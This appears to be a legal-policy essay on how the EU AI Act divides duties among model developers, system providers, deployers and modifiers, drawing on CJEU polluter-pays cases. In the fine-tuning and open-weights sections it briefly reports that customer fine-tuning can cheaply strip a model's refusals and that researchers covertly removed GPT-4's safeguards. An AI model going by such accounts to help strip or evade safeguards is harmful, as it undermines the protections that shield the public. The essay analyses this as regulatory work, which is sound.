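The December 2023 deal imposed binding duties on model developers and left other duties to companies further down the chain. Most of the developers' duties concern information. Only developers of the most capable models must also reduce the risks they find.

### What each company must do

The Act's main requirements for AI systems, as distinct from models, apply to high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

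| Who | Main duties | Effect on a fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Every model developer (Article 53) | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Mostly passes information downstream |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Evaluate and attack-test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and tampering | Corrects it at source, for systemic risks only |
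| Provider of a high-risk system (Articles 8 to 25) | Manage risks; check data; ensure accuracy and robustness; allow for human oversight; correct or withdraw a faulty system | Works around it in one product |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it; keep its logs for at least six months; report risks | Limits the harm and sends information back |

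Article 53 requires a developer to record its test results and explain the model's limitations to system providers, but it does not require the developer to remove a known bias before selling the model. The required copyright policy goes partly beyond documentation, because it affects what the developer may use as training data. For most models, these duties are fairly close to the model cards that Italy, France and Germany wanted, although the Act adds fines.

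Article 55 comes much closer to rectification at source. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, "including their sources", whether they stem from a model's development, release or use. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale. A bias that affects one letting agency would not qualify, though the same bias in a model that half of Europe's recruiters use might, since the definition includes effects on fundamental rights.

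A system provider corrects a fault at source if the fault arose in its own product, for example in a badly designed filter. If the fault came with the model, the provider is more like a waterworks filtering out a factory's discharge. Article 25 requires a written agreement under which suppliers, including model developers, give the provider of a high-risk system the information, technical access and assistance it needs. The agreement helps the provider work around the fault, but the developer does not have to repair the model.

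The failure reports that Brakel and Uuk wanted from users may also never reach the model developer. A deployer that sees a risk must suspend the system and tell the system provider and the authorities, but the Act does not expressly require the provider to tell the developer. The provider can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, but only about a breach of the rules.

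### What applies in December 2026

Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

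If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce the risk, fine a developer that refuses, and request the model's withdrawal. The AI Act thus supplies the authority that Article 191(2) does not, but only for models with systemic risk.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems inside products, Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

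For now, a language model's developer has enforceable duties under the Act, while a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model has few. The legislature postponed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards were not ready. Both sets of duties will apply once the delay ends, so the current difference is little evidence that the Act gives priority to the source.

### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

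*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the division of duties using four grounds for giving a company a duty: its control over the AI, its ability to foresee the harm, the benefit it draws, and its capability to act. The explanation does not rely on rectification at source.

A developer controls the training data, for instance, while a hospital controls whether a doctor checks the output. The developer can foresee that a language model may produce disinformation, and the hospital can foresee that its doctors may trust a diagnostic tool too much. The developer is capable of training a model to stop repeating personal data from its training set, but only the hospital can test the tool on its own patients. Teichmann compares the benefit ground to the polluter-pays principle, because those who profit from AI should pay part of the cost of making it safe.

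Control and capability explain better than "source" why deployers have duties. A doctor who can overrule a bad diagnosis is useful wherever the error began. Benefit is less helpful for deciding who should act, because developers, system providers and deployers all gain from AI.

None of this explains why Article 53 requires so little. Teichmann writes that the article obliges developers to take risk mitigation measures before release, as their control over the model would suggest, but its text contains no such duty. A law based on either control and capability or rectification at source would have made every developer repair serious flaws. The limits of Article 53 probably come more from the 2023 compromise than from either approach.

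In unclear cases, Teichmann would ask who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can address the problem. This will often be the company where the fault began, but it will be a different company when the original one can no longer repair the fault.

### When there is more than one polluter

Courts in environmental cases have had to decide who is responsible when several parties contributed to the damage. In the CJEU's *Paul Van de Walle and Others v Texaco Belgium SA* (2004), Texaco supplied fuel to a Brussels petrol station run by an independent manager. Builders renovating the house next door had to stop work when water full of fuel seeped into the cellar, according to Estates Gazette's *Re Van de Walle and others*.

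The Court held that the leaked fuel was waste and that the manager was its holder, because he had bought the fuel and had it in stock when it escaped. Texaco could also count as a holder, not merely because it had supplied the fuel, but only if the leak and the poor state of the tanks were attributable to a breach of its contract or to other conduct that made it liable.

*Commune de Mesquer* involved a longer chain. One Total company sold heavy fuel oil to another, which chartered the tanker *Erika* to carry it to Italy. The ship sank off Brittany in December 1999, and the municipality of Mesquer sued both companies for the cost of cleaning its coast. The Court's press release, *The ‘polluter pays’ principle requires financial liability to be imposed* (2008), explains that the shipowner could have to pay because it had the oil when it became waste. The charterer could also be responsible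 if it had added to the risk of pollution, for example by choosing the ship carelessly. If a compensation fund did not cover the cost and the law shielded the shipowner and charterer, the oil's producer could have to pay, but only if its own conduct had contributed to the risk.

Both judgments concern who pays after a spill. The CJEU's *Standley & Ors* (1999) is more useful for regulation because it concerned controls on farming, and the farmers who brought the case relied on rectification at source. The British government had identified three rivers in eastern England as at risk from nitrates, which meant restrictions on farms in the surrounding land. EU law set a limit of 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre. The farmers objected that much of the nitrate came through the air from industry and traffic, and that the government should reduce that pollution at source instead of placing the whole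 burden on them.

The Court held that the rules applied if farming made a "significant contribution" to a total above the limit, and that the government did not have to work out farming's exact share. But farmers did not have to bear the burden of removing pollution they had not contributed to, and the authorities had to take other sources into account. The Court treated the argument about rectification at source as part of the argument about proportionality, and rejected both. The farmers had used "source" in its causal sense, and the Court neither endorsed nor questioned that reading.

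A workable test for AI follows from these cases, although the CJEU has not set one. A company is a source if its own conduct contributed significantly to the risk, even if others also contributed. Making the product is not enough by itself.

### A flaw present from training

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a language model that rates applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. The model's developer chose the training data and decided how to test the model, so it is a source of the discrimination. The software firm may have added to the bias by training the model further on a client's past hiring decisions. Under the reasoning in *Standley*, the firm's contribution does not excuse the developer, but the developer should not have to correct what the firm added.

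Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest a way to tell whether a fault came from the original model or from later changes. The developer keeps a copy of the original, and investigators run the same job applications through both versions. If the original also marks down foreign-sounding names, the fault was there from the start. If it doesn't, the later changes are the likely cause. This is a good method, provided that investigators test the original on job applications, because a model can do well on a general bias test and still discriminate when it reads a CV.

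Unless the bias amounts to a systemic risk, the Act instead gives the lighter duty to the developer, the company at the source. The developer has to document the model, and from December 2027 the software firm has to deal with the discrimination.

Hacker and Holweg favour "risk containment at the source" because one developer can generally act more cheaply than many companies downstream. They use this to argue against an early Commission view that a model which only writes code is too narrow to count as general-purpose. Such code may end up in hospitals, banks and cars, and the companies that use it may know little about the model's limitations.

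### A safeguard removed by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. A developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a customer's fine-tuning could then undo the refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research showing that this is fairly cheap and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. Researchers covertly removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own interface. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

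The customer is clearly a source in this case. The developer may be one too, if it sold access to fine-tuning without checking how customers used it. It would then resemble a charterer that took too little care over the ship.

The customer's duties under the Act are uncertain. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The article does not mention changes to models. Recital 109 adds only that, after fine-tuning, a model provider's obligations should be limited to the change. Hacker and Holweg conclude that some modifiers must become model providers themselves, because otherwise an organisation could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result.

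Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a model provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If computation is proportional to cost, fine-tuning this model would take under 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

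The one-third rule is easy to apply and spares many small firms, but it will miss almost everyone who removes a safeguard. Hacker and Holweg would keep it and add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. Fine-tuning a model on well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no concern, but a company that fine-tuned one on hate speech would become a provider however little computation it used.

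Williams and colleagues propose a different test. If the original model was already regulated, a modifier would have duties when it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

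Hacker and Holweg's test is closer to *Mesquer*, where the question was whether a company had contributed to the risk, not whether it had meant to. It should also catch more modifiers that add to the risk by accident, but it requires every modifier to carry out a check, including small firms with little expertise. The proposal from Williams and colleagues is easier on such firms, but could miss a firm that weakened a safeguard without noticing.

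The number of modifiers makes this a serious problem. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They therefore propose starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for the original developers, who would have to work out which modifications are dangerous and guard against them where feasible. A developer could screen its customers, limit fine-tuning or leave a safety margin in its tests. Regulators would watch for harm from modified models and extend duties to some modifiers if necessary.

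This order of priority is sensible when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. But, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, it could lead developers to ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely, and it could leave a regulator with no direct power over a reckless modifier.

### A sound model put to an unsuitable use

If a personnel department pastes a few applications into ChatGPT to decide whom to interview, the employer has created the risk by choosing that use. On Hacker and Holweg's reading of Article 25, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if its staff check the results by hand. The model developer resembles the oil producer in *Mesquer*, which had to pay only if its own conduct had added to the risk. The developer might have added to the risk by advertising the model for recruitment or concealing a known weakness.

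The original system provider must still cooperate with the employer and supply information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is a milder version of the opt-out in the Council's 2022 position.

A flaw can also lie in the material a company gives a sound model. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that looks up its answers in outdated manuals, so a worker could be hurt. Testing the model may not reveal the error, because the test would compare its answers with the same manuals. To correct the fault at source, the company has to replace the manuals. The source is therefore downstream of the model developer, and a duty on the developer would not address it.

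### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. The developer can release a corrected version if someone finds a flaw, but it cannot alter or recall the copies on other people's computers. The Commission has the power to ask for a model's withdrawal, but using it would not remove most of those copies either.

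Article 53 exempts openly licensed models from its two documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption. Teichmann explains the exemption by saying that developers lose control of a model once it is "in the wild", which makes some obligations impractical for them and moves the burden to whoever deploys it.

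That explanation does not fit the Act well. A developer can write documentation whether or not it controls the copies, and developers of open models with systemic risk keep their duties even though they lose just as much control. A better reason, given in Recital 102, is that publishing a model in this way already makes it fairly transparent.

Loss of control is also a poor excuse because the developer chose to give up control. In *Mesquer*, the charterer left the voyage to a carrier, but it could still be responsible for its choice of ship. For an AI developer, the corresponding choice is whether to publish the weights. After publication, no one can correct the model for all its users, so rectification at source favours duties before release. A developer could fine-tune away its own safeguards, test what the model can then do, and keep the weights private if the model proves too dangerous.

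Once an open model is released, regulators have to rely more on the people and companies that modify it. Williams and colleagues write that many upstream duties become impractical for open models, since the developer may have little oversight of what people do with their copies. They add that someone who has the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of a modification than a customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers. Relying on modifiers helps when they are responsible companies, but a person who removes the safeguards to plan an attack is unlikely to register with a regulator.

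Strict duties before release might also lead a cautious developer to withhold a model that would have done much more good than harm, because no developer can predict every modification. Openness lets companies correct some faults themselves, as Engler's handover proposal would. The case for acting before release is therefore strongest where one altered copy could do great damage, and weaker for faults that users can repair.
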